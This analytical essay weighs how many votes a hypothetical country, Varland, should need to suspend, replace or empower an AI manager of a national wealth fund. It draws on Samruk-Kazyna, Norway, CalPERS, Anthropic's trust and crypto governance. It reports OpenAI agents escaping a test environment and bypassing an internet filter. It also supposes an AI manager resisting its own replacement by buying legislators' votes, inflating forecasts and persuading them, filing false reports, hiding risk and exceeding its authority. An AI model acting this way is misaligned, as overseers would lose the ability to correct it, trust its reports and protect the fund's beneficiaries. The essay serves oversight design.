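A threshold's effect depends partly on whether the captor wants to spend the fund or control it. A captor who wants to spend the money needs enough votes only once, so a high threshold makes the raid harder and does not help the captor afterwards. The threshold works best against a narrow majority, such as the one that passed Ireland's 2010 law. It does little to stop a withdrawal that most parties support, and it cannot stop a loan or an appointment that the rule does not cover.

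A high threshold also protects a captor once it is in charge. Suppose Varland has two blocs, one of which would capture the fund if it could, and each has an even chance of winning the election held every four years. Under a simple-majority rule, the captor takes control after eight years on average and keeps it for another eight. If changing control instead takes two-thirds of the seats, which each bloc wins at one election in ten, the first capture comes after 40 years on average but lasts another 40.

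In the very long run, the captor controls the fund half the time under either rule. The founders may still prefer the higher threshold because it delays the first capture, which protects the fund's early beneficiaries for a long time. That advantage disappears if a captor already controls the fund when the founders adopt the rule.

Captors can also use their time in office to make themselves harder to remove. If the captor changes the electoral law so that the other bloc wins a two-thirds majority only once in twenty elections, each capture lasts 80 years on average and the captor controls the fund two-thirds of the time. The higher threshold therefore protects well against a faction that never reaches it, but a faction that reaches it once can keep the fund long after losing its supermajority, and even its majority.

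## Correcting a failing AI manager under a high threshold

A rule that protects a fund's manager from political interference also protects a manager that is failing. No AI manager appears to have full control of a national fund, so no legislature has yet had to remove one by a two-thirds vote. The nearest evidence comes from funds where AI systems have a smaller role, and from human managers with constitutional protection.

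### AI systems in public funds today

A system called SKAI has the most formal role, at Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's $96 billion state holding company. In *First in the Region* (2025), Samruk-Kazyna announced that SKAI had joined its board of directors with voting rights. The annual report's chapter *Board of Directors and its Committees* dates this to 26 September 2025 and records that SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings in the rest of that year. An official said at a briefing in January 2026 that SKAI gives an opinion on each agenda item and votes accordingly. SKAI and the other directors had voted for almost everything, according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026). SKAI's vote has probably changed few decisions, if any.

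SKAI's board seat may also be unlawful. TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* reported in January 2026 that Kazakhstan's financial regulator had told an association of minority shareholders that only a natural person can be a director of a joint-stock company. Samruk-Kazyna still listed SKAI as a director in August. The chapter *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* in a draft share-listing document for the national railway describes SKAI as an additional member "on a pilot basis".

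The government could easily remove SKAI, because it is the only shareholder and can end any director's term early. It can also replace management quickly. On 12 November 2026 anti-corruption officers detained the chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, on suspicion of corruption, according to Trend's *Former Astana mayor Zhenis Kassymbek takes helm of Samruk-Kazyna* (2026). The government appointed his successor 19 days later.

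At Norway's wealth fund, AI systems mostly inform the people who make decisions. Cyprus Mail's *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI driven decisions* (2026) reports that about half of the fund's roughly 700 employees write their own tools with Claude, Anthropic's language model. Officials expect to let AI agents make some limited decisions while people monitor them, but not yet, because the tools still make errors. AI already helps staff judge when to trade. The fund's chief executive told parliament that AI had contributed significantly to a 30 per cent cut in trading costs between 2023 and 2025 (Tangen, *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, 2026).

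A fund manager as independent of the finance ministry as Norway's could presumably hand one type of decision after another to AI systems without a vote in parliament. If the founders had required a two-thirds majority to change the manager, that rule might then protect a system that no legislature had chosen.

### California protects the manager

In 1991, facing a budget deficit, California Governor Pete Wilson and the Legislature took $1.9 billion from CalPERS, the pension fund for state and many local employees. They also gave its actuarial work to an appointee under the governor's control, according to the advocacy group Govern For California.

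The actuary's forecasts determine how much employers must pay in. To cover a payment of $100 due in twenty years, an employer must set aside about $31 today if the fund is forecast to earn 6 per cent a year, but only about $21 if the forecast is 8 per cent. A governor who controls the forecast can therefore reduce the state's required contribution without withdrawing anything from the fund.

Public employee unions responded with Proposition 162, a constitutional amendment that 51 per cent of voters approved in November 1992. Supporters wanted to protect pension funds from political raids, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boards Seek Authority Over Pension Funds* (1992). The amendment gave each public pension board complete authority over its assets and actuarial work, and required it to put members' benefits first, according to a summary by Los Angeles Fire and Police Pensions. The Legislature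 cannot change the size of a board that has some employee-elected members, or how people join and leave it, unless voters agree.

The Los Angeles Times editorial *Wrong Vehicle for Pension Reform* opposed the amendment, arguing that boards would get too much power and give too little weight to taxpayers' costs. California's Legislative Analyst's Office wondered how many ordinary state laws would still bind the boards. A state appeals court partly answered that question in 2003, ruling that the amendment did not let CalPERS exempt its staff from civil service rules or raise its board members' pay.

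The Legislature can still ban particular investments if the ban is consistent with a board's duties to its members, and it sets the level of benefits, which it cut for new employees in 2012. But it cannot write an investment strategy for CalPERS, lower the forecast, or restructure the board without voters' approval. CalPERS lost nearly a quarter of its value in the year to June 2009. Two years later, Governor Jerry Brown proposed adding two independent members with financial expertise to the board, which would have required voters' approval. The 2012 pension law left out his proposal.

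It is hard to say how much harm the protection did. Most pension funds lost heavily in 2009, so the loss alone did not prove the board incompetent. The forecast of investment returns is a better example of a slow correction. The Los Angeles Times' *How a governor's bid to exert control over California public pensions backfired* (2016) notes that the amendment gave CalPERS permanent control of this forecast. The board did not decide to lower it from 7.5 to 7 per cent until December 2016. Govern For California, an opponent of the amendment, blames the events of 1991 and 1992 for $500 billion in costs, but the Legislature itself raised pensions in 1999, relying on CalPERS's optimistic forecast.

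California's voters could also have petitioned to repeal the protection and done so by simple majority, without the Legislature. A fund that required a two-thirds vote at every stage would be harder to correct.

### Fast losses

Suppose an AI manager runs a $1 trillion fund and loses 0.5 per cent of what remains every week. The fund loses about 2 per cent ($20 billion) in four weeks and 23 per cent ($229 billion) in a year. The table applies the same rate to the time some human institutions have taken to make a change.

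| Change | Time taken | Loss at 0.5% a week |
|---|---|---|
| Norway's new mandate after the vote of November 2025 | 3 days | 0.2% |
| New chief executive at Samruk-Kazyna | 19 days | 1.4% |
| Congress's consent after New Mexico's vote | 51 days | 3.6% |
| Canada's pension reform of the 1990s | About 2 years | 41% |
| The IMF's quota reform | About 5 years | 73% |
| Merging the Alaska Permanent Fund's accounts | Unfinished after 26 years | Over 99% |

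A legislature would probably act faster in a real emergency, since the slower changes were not responses to a manager who was losing money every week. Norway's parliament took only a day to suspend the fund's ethical exclusions, but suspending a rule is quicker than agreeing on a new one. The finance ministry is expected to present its proposals for new rules in spring 2027, according to HotNews.ro.

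Anyone who knew the fund's holdings and their market prices could see a loss in listed shares and bonds, but losses in property or private companies may stay hidden until someone revalues them. It is harder to tell whether the manager caused the loss. Norway's fund lost 1.9 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, about as much as the failing fund loses in four weeks, yet by 29 April it was up 4.2 per cent for the year. If legislators had moved a similar fund into cash at the end of March, they would have missed about $61 billion of gains for every $1 trillion it held in January.

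Comparing the fund's return with a benchmark, the market index set in the manager's mandate, helps to separate a bad manager from a bad market. The comparison reveals a bad manager sooner when the mandate keeps the fund closer to the benchmark. Suppose the fund's return differs from the benchmark's with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points a year, roughly the limit in Norway's mandate. A shortfall of half a percentage point in one week would then be nearly three times the normal weekly variation, and suspicious almost immediately.

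If the manager has more freedom and the standard deviation is 10 points a year, the same steady shortfall takes about 31 weeks to reach twice the normal variation for that period. Chance alone would produce a shortfall that large about one time in forty. By then, the fund has lost $144 billion if the benchmark has stayed flat. A legislature might reach a two-thirds majority within weeks in the first case, but could reasonably argue for much of a year in the second.

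### Slow drift from the mandate

A fund's risk can change a great deal without the manager breaking any limit. Technology companies rose from about 20 per cent of the Norwegian fund's shareholdings in mid-2021 to about 32 per cent in mid-2026. The fund's deputy chief executive, Trond Grande, called this a feature of the market rather than a position the fund had taken, in Observer's *Norway Oil Fund CEO Nicolai Tangen Pushes Back on Tech Caps* (2026). In September 2026 Tangen, the chief executive, and the central bank governor advised the finance ministry against limits on individual companies or sectors.

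Anyone could see the shift in the published holdings, so the dispute is about whether to correct it. A critic can argue that Norway's savings now depend too heavily on a few American companies. A defender can reply that the fund is following its benchmark, as the mandate intends. Reaching two-thirds for either view could take years, and a large fund might push down prices if it sold quickly.

An AI manager could also take risks that the limits do not measure. For example, it might sell other investors insurance against a market crash. The fund would collect a premium nearly every month, and its returns would look high and steady until a crash came. A risk specialist might notice in the first year, but she would be asking legislators to dismiss a manager that was beating its benchmark. Most would probably wait, and two-thirds might agree only after the fund had lost the money.

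Mediocre performance is even harder to prove. Norway's fund trailed its benchmark by 0.28 percentage points in 2025. With a standard deviation of 1.25 points a year, a shortfall of that size would have to continue for about 80 years before the total was twice the variation normally expected from chance over that period.

### Misleading reports

Legislators can detect a false report only if they have another source of information, such as an independent auditor, a whistleblower or the bank that holds the assets. Samruk-Kazyna shows how one organization can end up checking itself. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev complained in December 2026 that it writes its own procurement rules, does the buying and oversees compliance. Purchases between its own companies made up 57 per cent of its non-competitive procurement, according to *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Omirgazy, 2026).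 An AI manager that valued the fund's unlisted investments and also drafted the reports to parliament would have a similar conflict of interest.

CalPERS had a similar problem with a human manager. Fred Buenrostro, its chief executive until 2008, pleaded guilty in 2014 to a bribery conspiracy that included false documents about fees. Federal investigators took years to build the case.

With an AI manager, legislators might also disagree about why a report was false. Its supporters could blame an inflated valuation on a software fault that needed only a repair, while its critics could call it deliberate deception and seek to replace the system. Members who had praised the fund's results would have a reason to prefer the milder explanation. Two-thirds would probably agree once an independent audit had confirmed a serious falsehood. But the audit could take months, and under the usual default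 the system would keep investing and writing reports in the meantime.

### Action outside authority

An AI manager might borrow in the fund's name without permission, or break into a company's computers to get information. Such acts should be harder to dispute than bad investing, because a legislature can compare what the system did with what it had permission to do. If someone noticed the violation, two-thirds of legislators could therefore agree on a response fairly quickly.

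The owner of an AI system may not be the first to notice that it is misbehaving. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July 2026 AI models OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

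OpenAI acted faster once it knew. It paused some training for two weeks and introduced stricter monitoring. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it cited both the attack and early evidence that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking. It now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the $1 trillion fund were losing 0.5 per cent a week, an hour's delay would cost it about $30 million.

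On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed a filter restricting its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and by 25 September had announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. A five-day delay would cost the fund about $3.6 billion, a tenth of what it would lose while waiting 51 days for Congress.

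The comparison shows only how fast an owner can stop its own system when it needs nobody else's vote. Pausing a training run delays the company's work and costs it money, whereas a fund that stops trading still holds investments whose prices keep changing. Speed also doesn't show good judgement, since one decision-maker can stop a sound system as quickly as a faulty one. The September incident happened after OpenAI introduced the new monitoring, so its quick response in August had not solved the problem. A government with the same power over a fund could halt a dangerous manager in an hour, but it could also install one just as quickly that would lend to its railway.

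### How a manager could keep a third of the votes

In Varland's parliament of 100 members, 34 can keep a manager in place under a two-thirds rule. An AI manager might seek their support even without human ambitions. If it were instructed to maximize long-term returns, it might treat its replacement as a threat to those returns. The company that supplied the system would also want to keep its contract.

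A manager whose mandate let it influence payouts could use them to win votes. An extra $500 for each of 10 million residents would cost $5 billion, which is what the failing $1 trillion fund loses in its first week. A manager with no control over payouts could still choose where to invest, and might favour the districts of 34 members with investments that could each be defensible on their own. In Canada, a manager could prevent an amendment to the investment board's Act just by keeping Ontario's government content.

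Controlling information could be an even easier way for the manager to keep its position. Before a vote on its dismissal, it might forecast that a replacement would cost the fund $50 billion. Legislators would struggle to check that forecast if no one else understood the portfolio as well. Samruk-Kazyna bars directors from voting on matters in which they have a conflict of interest, according to its *Board of Directors* page. That rule should stop SKAI from voting on its own seat, but the other directors could still read its opinion.

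Some evidence suggests that an AI system could also be good at persuading the legislators. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people, that compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

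The advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts matched an AI system that had to write at human speed and length. A fund's manager would have plenty of information to supply, but the experiments did not test legislators deciding whether to dismiss it. The threefold advantage in fundraising may not hold in parliament, because legislators have advisers and party loyalties and would also hear from people who wanted the manager gone.

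Under a high threshold, the AI manager's arguments could matter even if they have only a small effect on each party's vote. On Varland's nine-party council, each party backs a needed correction with probability 0.7. If the manager's arguments reduce that to 0.6, the chance that the correction passes falls from 90 per cent to 73 per cent under the five-vote rule. Under the six-vote rule, which requires two-thirds, it falls from 73 per cent to 48 per cent.

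### The case for making dismissal hard

A low threshold is also dangerous, because it would let a government remove a sound manager after one bad year. Norway's fund has now fallen behind its benchmark for three years in a row, which Tangen attributes mainly to its property investments, but it has beaten the benchmark by an average of 0.24 percentage points a year since it began. A manager whose true average lead was that large, and whose yearly results varied around it with a standard deviation of 1 point, would still fall behind in about 41 per cent of years. A government that wanted an excuse to dismiss the manager would therefore rarely have to wait long. The manager would also have about a one in three chance of falling behind three years in a row within any given decade.

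The threat of dismissal could also make the fund perform worse. A manager that expected a vote after every bad year would have a reason to avoid investments that take ten years to pay off, even though a fund for future generations is unusually well placed to make them. Each replacement would also have no record of managing that fund and might sell good investments at bad prices while rebuilding the portfolio.

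A government might also dismiss the manager for refusing a favour. Varland's cheap railway loan resembles real loans in Kazakhstan, where the national railway has borrowed from Samruk-Kazyna mostly at below-market rates, some as low as 0.075 per cent, for between 13 and 50 years. Samruk-Kazyna's purpose includes developing the national economy, so those loans may well be proper policy. But it is hard for directors to refuse an improper loan when the government can dismiss them early.

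An AI manager may need this protection more than a human one, who can resign under pressure and explain why to the newspapers. A government that controlled an AI system could change its instructions overnight, and the loan to the railway would then look like any other investment decision. Ministers could also describe the system's refusal to lend as a malfunction, and few legislators could tell whether that was true. In 1991 California's politicians took both the money and control of the forecasts from a fund whose board lacked constitutional protection.

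Which danger matters more depends partly on how often an AI manager would fail. Suppose raids would cost Varland 2 billion crowns a year on average, as before, and a failing AI manager would cost 23 billion before anyone could stop it by other means. The best threshold on the nine-party council would be five votes if such a failure happened once every ten years, and seven if it happened once every fifty. Nobody can yet estimate that frequency from experience, because no national fund has had such a manager.

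## Rules that make it easier to stop a manager than to empower one

Varland's founders cannot know how often an AI manager will fail, so any single threshold for dismissing one is partly a guess. They could make a wrong guess less damaging by requiring few votes to suspend a manager and many to give it new powers. Suspending a sound manager for three months does limited harm, whereas letting a bad one lend to the railway or audit itself could lose much of the fund.

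### Four votes, five votes and seven

Suppose four votes on the nine-party council are enough to suspend the manager for three months while an outside auditor examines the fund. Replacing the manager takes five votes, and widening its powers or weakening anyone's oversight of it takes seven. With the probabilities used earlier, the council reaches the four votes needed for suspension in 97 per cent of real failures, and a harmful extension of the manager's powers passes 2.5 per cent of the time.

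But the council would also suspend a sound manager 52 per cent of the time. If it votes once a year and the manager fails in one year out of ten, it would make about 10 justified suspensions and 47 unjustified ones in a century. About 17 per cent of its suspensions would therefore follow a real failure.

A suspension therefore needs to produce new evidence. If no party changes its mind during the three months, the council will replace 90 per cent of failing managers and 27 per cent of sound ones, as it would under a plain five-vote rule. If the auditor's report improves the parties' judgement a little, so that each votes to replace a failing manager with probability 0.8 and a sound one with probability 0.3, the council will replace 96 per cent of failing managers and only 5 per cent of sound ones. This is probably somewhat optimistic, because a party that voted for the suspension may not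 want to admit a mistake, and so may not judge the report afresh.

The other five parties must not be able to lift the suspension the next day, or the real threshold would be five. A fixed period also prevents the cycle of repeal and re-enactment that Barberà and Jackson describe.

The design helps most with two of the four kinds of failure discussed earlier, fast losses and unauthorised acts. Losing 0.5 per cent a week for three months would cost Varland's 100 billion crown fund about 6.3 billion. A suspension also lets an auditor check the manager's reports without the manager's help. The design does little about slow drift from the mandate, because an audit cannot establish whether the holdings are wise.

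### The price of a false alarm

The cost of a false suspension depends mostly on what the fund does while the manager is suspended. Suppose Varland's manager normally beats its benchmark by 0.24 percentage points a year, as Norway's has on average, and every purchase or sale costs 0.2 per cent of the amount traded.

| During a three-month suspension | Likely cost if the manager was sound |
|---|---|
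| The fund keeps its holdings and stops trading | 0.06 billion crowns |
| It exchanges half its holdings for an index fund, then reverses the exchange | 0.46 billion |
| It sells everything for cash earning 3 per cent a year, then buys it all back | 0.9 billion |

These are averages. A fund that sold everything just before a month like April 2026 could miss 6 billion crowns of gains.

Suppose again that the manager fails once every ten years, and that each failure costs 23 billion crowns unless a suspension stops it. Lowering the threshold for suspension from five votes to four is then worthwhile if a false alarm costs less than about 0.75 billion. If the manager fails only once every fifty years, a false alarm must cost less than about 0.14 billion. The lower threshold is worthwhile at both failure rates if a suspension halts trading, but at neither if it moves the money into cash. If it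 moves the money into the index fund, the lower threshold is worthwhile only if failures are fairly common. This assumes that the auditor's evidence persuades a fifth party to vote for replacement when only four had backed the suspension.

The power to suspend a manager can also cause harm that is harder to measure. The owner of a toll road might refuse to spend a year negotiating a sale with a manager whom four parties could suspend halfway through. A human manager might resign after an unjustified suspension, though an AI system could resume where it stopped if its supplier still offered it.

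### Suspension as a threat

Four parties that can suspend the manager can also demand something in return for not doing so. They might ask for a new hospital in one district, much as minorities in Alaska's legislature used their votes on savings to bargain. The majority should be willing to pay no more than the suspension would cost it. That is 0.06 billion crowns if the fund only stops trading and 0.9 billion if it moves into cash, so the four parties have less bargaining power when a suspension only stops trading.

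A captor that controls three parties needs only one of the other six to agree to suspend a sound manager, and would get that agreement 95 per cent of the time. It could then try again as soon as the suspension ended. Even without a captor, a sound manager would last about two votes on average if the council could vote every month and the parties judged afresh each time.

The founders could limit failed suspensions by letting each party support only one in a four-year term. A suspension fails if the council does not go on to replace the manager. Since each suspension needs four of the nine parties, the manager would face at most two failed suspensions per term under this limit. But if the manager really did fail in the fourth year, only one party might still be free to act. Five parties should therefore always be able to suspend the manager, even if they have supported failed suspensions before.

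Another safeguard is to end the suspension after 30 days unless five parties confirm it. If the auditor has reported by then and the report improves the parties' judgement as before, they would confirm 98 per cent of justified suspensions and 10 per cent of unjustified ones. The average false alarm would last about 36 days instead of three months. Thirty days may be enough to check that the fund's shares exist and that the system kept to its permissions, but it is probably too short to value a portfolio of office buildings.

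The low threshold works better when the captor wants to keep a failing manager. If three captured parties vote against every suspension, the council still suspends a failing manager 74 per cent of the time with a threshold of four, compared with 42 per cent with a threshold of five. The manager's own persuasion also matters less at the lower threshold, where the effect assumed earlier would reduce the chance of a suspension only from 97 per cent to 90.

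### Where the design is weak

A captor could use the five-vote rule for replacing the manager to get around the seven-vote rule for new powers. With three parties under its control, it would win a replacement vote 77 per cent of the time. If the same five votes also chose the successor, the captor could install a system willing to lend to the railway under the existing mandate.

Varland could reduce this risk by separating dismissal from appointment. Five votes would dismiss the manager, and the fund's money would then move into an index fund or to a successor from a shortlist that the parties did not write. Choosing anyone else would take seven votes. This would give people a reason to try to control whoever writes the shortlist, but five votes would not be enough to dismiss a manager and appoint a friend from outside it.

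The seven-vote rule can also block a correction, because some faults come from giving the manager too little freedom. For example, Minnesota's old payout rule pushed its school fund towards bonds. A correction that widens the manager's powers passes only 46 per cent of the time at seven votes. Norway's November 2025 decision to suspend the ethical exclusions would presumably count as widening those powers. It won 83 per cent of the votes cast, which is above the seven-out-of-nine threshold of 78 per cent, but few changes are so popular.

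Sponsors would also have a reason to describe a change that needs seven votes as one that needs five. Arbitrum, a network for cryptocurrency transactions, has had to deal with the same problem. Holders of its token vote on its software and spending, and its constitution sets a stricter test for "Constitutional" proposals, which include changes to the constitution itself and to the network's software. The Arbitrum Foundation advises members to vote against any proposal with the wrong label. A voter who likes a proposal might ignore this advice, so a fund would do better to have a court or auditor check the label before the vote.

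### Certified emergencies and automatic defaults

Varland could make it harder to suspend a manager in general, but easier when an independent body certifies an emergency, as the European Stability Mechanism does for urgent loans. The following table assumes that each certifying body recognises 90 per cent of real failures and wrongly certifies an emergency for 10 per cent of sound managers. The last two columns show the results when three parties are captured and always vote for the captor's side.

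| Votes needed to suspend | Failing manager suspended | Sound manager suspended | Failing manager suspended despite three captured parties | Sound manager suspended with their help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 97% | 52% | 74% | 95% |
| Six | 73% | 10% | 12% | 46% |
| Six, or four if an auditor certifies a failure | 95% | 14% | 68% | 51% |
| Six, or four if two of three bodies certify a failure | 97% | 11% | 73% | 47% |

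Certification keeps most of the benefit of the four-vote rule while removing most of its false alarms. It also limits what anyone can gain by controlling the auditor. If the auditor never certifies anything, Varland is left with the plain six-vote rule, and if the auditor always certifies, it is left with the four-vote rule. The auditor cannot suspend anyone without the parties in either case. However, the three bodies may all rely on data from the manager, in which case a second certificate adds little.

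A default rule can take effect even if the parties disagree completely. Canada's pension plan adjusts contributions and benefits by formula when ministers are deadlocked, and a fund could similarly suspend its manager. Suppose Varland's rules suspend the manager whenever the fund falls 3 percentage points behind its benchmark within a calendar year, and five parties must vote to reinstate it. A manager losing 0.5 per cent a week against the benchmark would reach the limit in six weeks, at a cost of about 3 billion crowns. A minority could not block the suspension or use the rule as a threat.

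A sound manager with a tight mandate like Norway's would hit that limit by bad luck in about one year out of sixty. Under the looser mandate considered earlier, where results vary by 10 percentage points a year, a sound manager would hit it in about three years out of four. An automatic default therefore suits only a manager with little freedom. It also misses failures that do not show up in the measured return, such as a false valuation or a large bet that the market will not crash.

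Some founders may prefer to protect the principal very strictly and leave the choice of manager open. This makes sense because a bad choice of manager is easier to reverse than a raid on the principal. Spending the principal might take seven votes and a referendum, while five votes could change the manager at any time. Loans like the one to the railway would remain a gap, but Varland could close most of it by requiring seven votes for any loan to the government or its companies below the market rate. A subsidised loan with wide support could still pass, unlike under a complete ban.

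### A supermajority over the guardians

A fund can also appoint guardians to choose the manager's board and let a very large majority overrule them. The AI company Anthropic adopted such a rule for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. The Trust's special class of stock let it elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the Trust as an experiment that the company might not have got right the first time. Anthropic therefore included "failsafe" provisions that let a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) sets out two other routes, both of which required the trustees' agreement. The trustees could agree on a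 change with the stockholders, or with the directors until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. After that, the trustees would have been asking for consent from directors they had largely chosen.

Anthropic planned for the failsafe's supermajority to rise over time because it expected experience to reduce the need for changes and more powerful AI to raise the stakes. A fund could copy this by letting six parties overrule its guardians in the first five years and requiring eight afterwards. This schedule suits mistakes that appear early, but it would have worked badly for Alaska, where the flaw in the Permanent Fund's two accounts became serious only after decades of falling interest rates.

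How well a failsafe works also depends on who holds it. Anthropic's trustees are there partly to make the company accept costs for the sake of safety. Stockholders bear those costs, so they might agree almost unanimously to overrule the trustees just when the trustees were doing their job. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised doubts of this kind about the stockholders' override. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, on the blog ailabwatch, later reported finding the voting thresholds in the company's charter but said the blog's concerns all still stood in some form. Fortune (2026) described a paper that favored Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's but drew attention to a termination power held by a supermajority of investors.

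Anthropic proposed a different distribution of votes when it filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Under its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors. A company belonging to the seven co-founders gets 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. In a fund, this would be somewhat like letting the manager and its staff overrule the guardians. The founders may be less tempted by money than ordinary investors, since each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, but they run the company that the trustees are supposed to check.

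According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, if most of the founders cannot agree how to vote their share, its votes follow the split among the public shareholders. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the Trust's voting power should outlast that of the founders, who are best placed to overrule it.

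The trustees cannot quickly stop the chief executive, though. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they have no direct power of dismissal and must work through the directors they elect. If a fund's manager could lose billions while its guardians looked for new directors, the guardians would need a separate power to suspend the manager.

### Emergency powers at Arbitrum, ENS and Beanstalk

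Arbitrum's emergency rule is the opposite of Varland's. Its Security Council of 12 elected members is supposed to act immediately if someone finds a dangerous fault in the network's software. According to Tally, a governance voting website, nine members could change the software at once, while seven could do so only after delays of 3, 7 and 3 days. ChainSecurity's audit, *Security Council AIP*, covers a proposal to require nine votes for the slower route too.

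Arbitrum requires more votes for faster action because its council can do almost anything to the software in an emergency. A delay gives users a chance to withdraw their money before a change they distrust takes effect, and an immediate change removes that protection. Varland can let a decision with four votes take effect immediately only because it can do no more than pause the manager. If four votes were also enough to sell the fund's holdings or appoint a successor, the threshold would have to be much higher.

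A high threshold for emergency action works only if members reliably recognise emergencies. If each of the 12 members independently backed a needed repair with probability 0.7, at least nine would agree only 49 per cent of the time. Security specialists facing an obvious software fault might each back the repair with probability 0.9, and at least nine would then agree 97 per cent of the time. A similar panel might do well at spotting unauthorised trades, but it would probably do worse at judging whether a portfolio was too risky, since specialists disagree about that as much as politicians do.

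Arbitrum's voters can remove a member who neglects these duties, but according to *Security Council Members*, removal requires five-sixths of the votes cast, and the votes in favour must equal at least 10 per cent of all tokens eligible for voting. The council can also remove a member if nine of its members vote to do so.

ENS DAO, which governs a naming system for cryptocurrency users, has an eight-member council whose only power is to cancel malicious proposals. Any four members can do so. ENS created the council because few people voted and the treasury was large, so an attacker might have won a vote fairly cheaply. According to the ENS documentation, a captured council could cancel every proposal, including one to abolish it, so anyone can revoke the council's power after two years.

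A fund should be careful about copying the ENS rule, because four captured members who can cancel any proposal can also cancel the one to replace a failing manager. Unlike the power to stop a manager, the power to cancel proposals protects whoever is already in charge.

The cryptocurrency project Beanstalk had an emergency procedure that let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal after about a day, without waiting for the normal vote to finish. In April 2022, an attacker borrowed roughly $1 billion for a few seconds, used it to acquire more than two-thirds of the voting power, and approved a proposal that handed over the project's assets. Beanstalk lost about $180 million, and the attacker kept more than $75 million after repaying the loan.

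Beanstalk's two-thirds threshold offered little protection because the attacker could borrow votes without having a stake in the project. Counting only the votes that people held before the proposal appeared would have blocked this method, but a similar rule in Varland's council would not stop a captor from winning over a party for a single afternoon by promising it a ministry. Limiting what an emergency vote can do is safer. If Beanstalk's emergency route had only allowed members to freeze the assets, the attacker would have had to use the ordinary route to take them, and other members would have had several days to react.

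### Choices the founders still have to make

Someone has to decide what counts as a failure. A government that appoints the auditor can choose one who will certify a failure whenever it wants a new manager, while an auditor paid by the manager may be reluctant to certify one at all. Varland could divide the task among its state auditor, the bank that holds the assets and a foreign pension fund with no business in the province. It should also ask them narrow questions, because a bank can confirm that 3 billion crowns of shares are missing much more reliably than it can judge whether the manager's strategy is sound.

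The founders must also decide what the fund should hold during a suspension. Stopping all trade was the cheapest option in the earlier table, but it can be dangerous if the manager has borrowed money or sold insurance against a market crash, because somebody has to respond when prices move. Varland would need a small standby team with access to the accounts and permission to reduce risk, but not to make new investments. The team would cost money every year and might never act. If it relied on the same AI system as the manager, it might repeat the manager's fault.

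The last choice is how many votes it takes to change these rules. If five were enough, a majority could raise the threshold for suspension to nine and make its own chosen manager almost impossible to stop. Raising that threshold weakens oversight, so it should take seven votes, like any other change that weakens oversight. But someone who controlled three parties could then keep a badly designed rule in place indefinitely.

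Strengthening oversight could take only five votes, but restrictions would then accumulate, because each majority could add one after a scandal and later councils would need seven votes to remove it. After thirty years the manager might be obeying dozens of bans that most parties regretted. Varland could prevent this by making every added restriction lapse after ten years unless five parties renewed it. The founders would probably exempt the original thresholds, since anyone trying to capture the fund could wait for them to expire, but mistakes in those thresholds would then be the hardest to correct.
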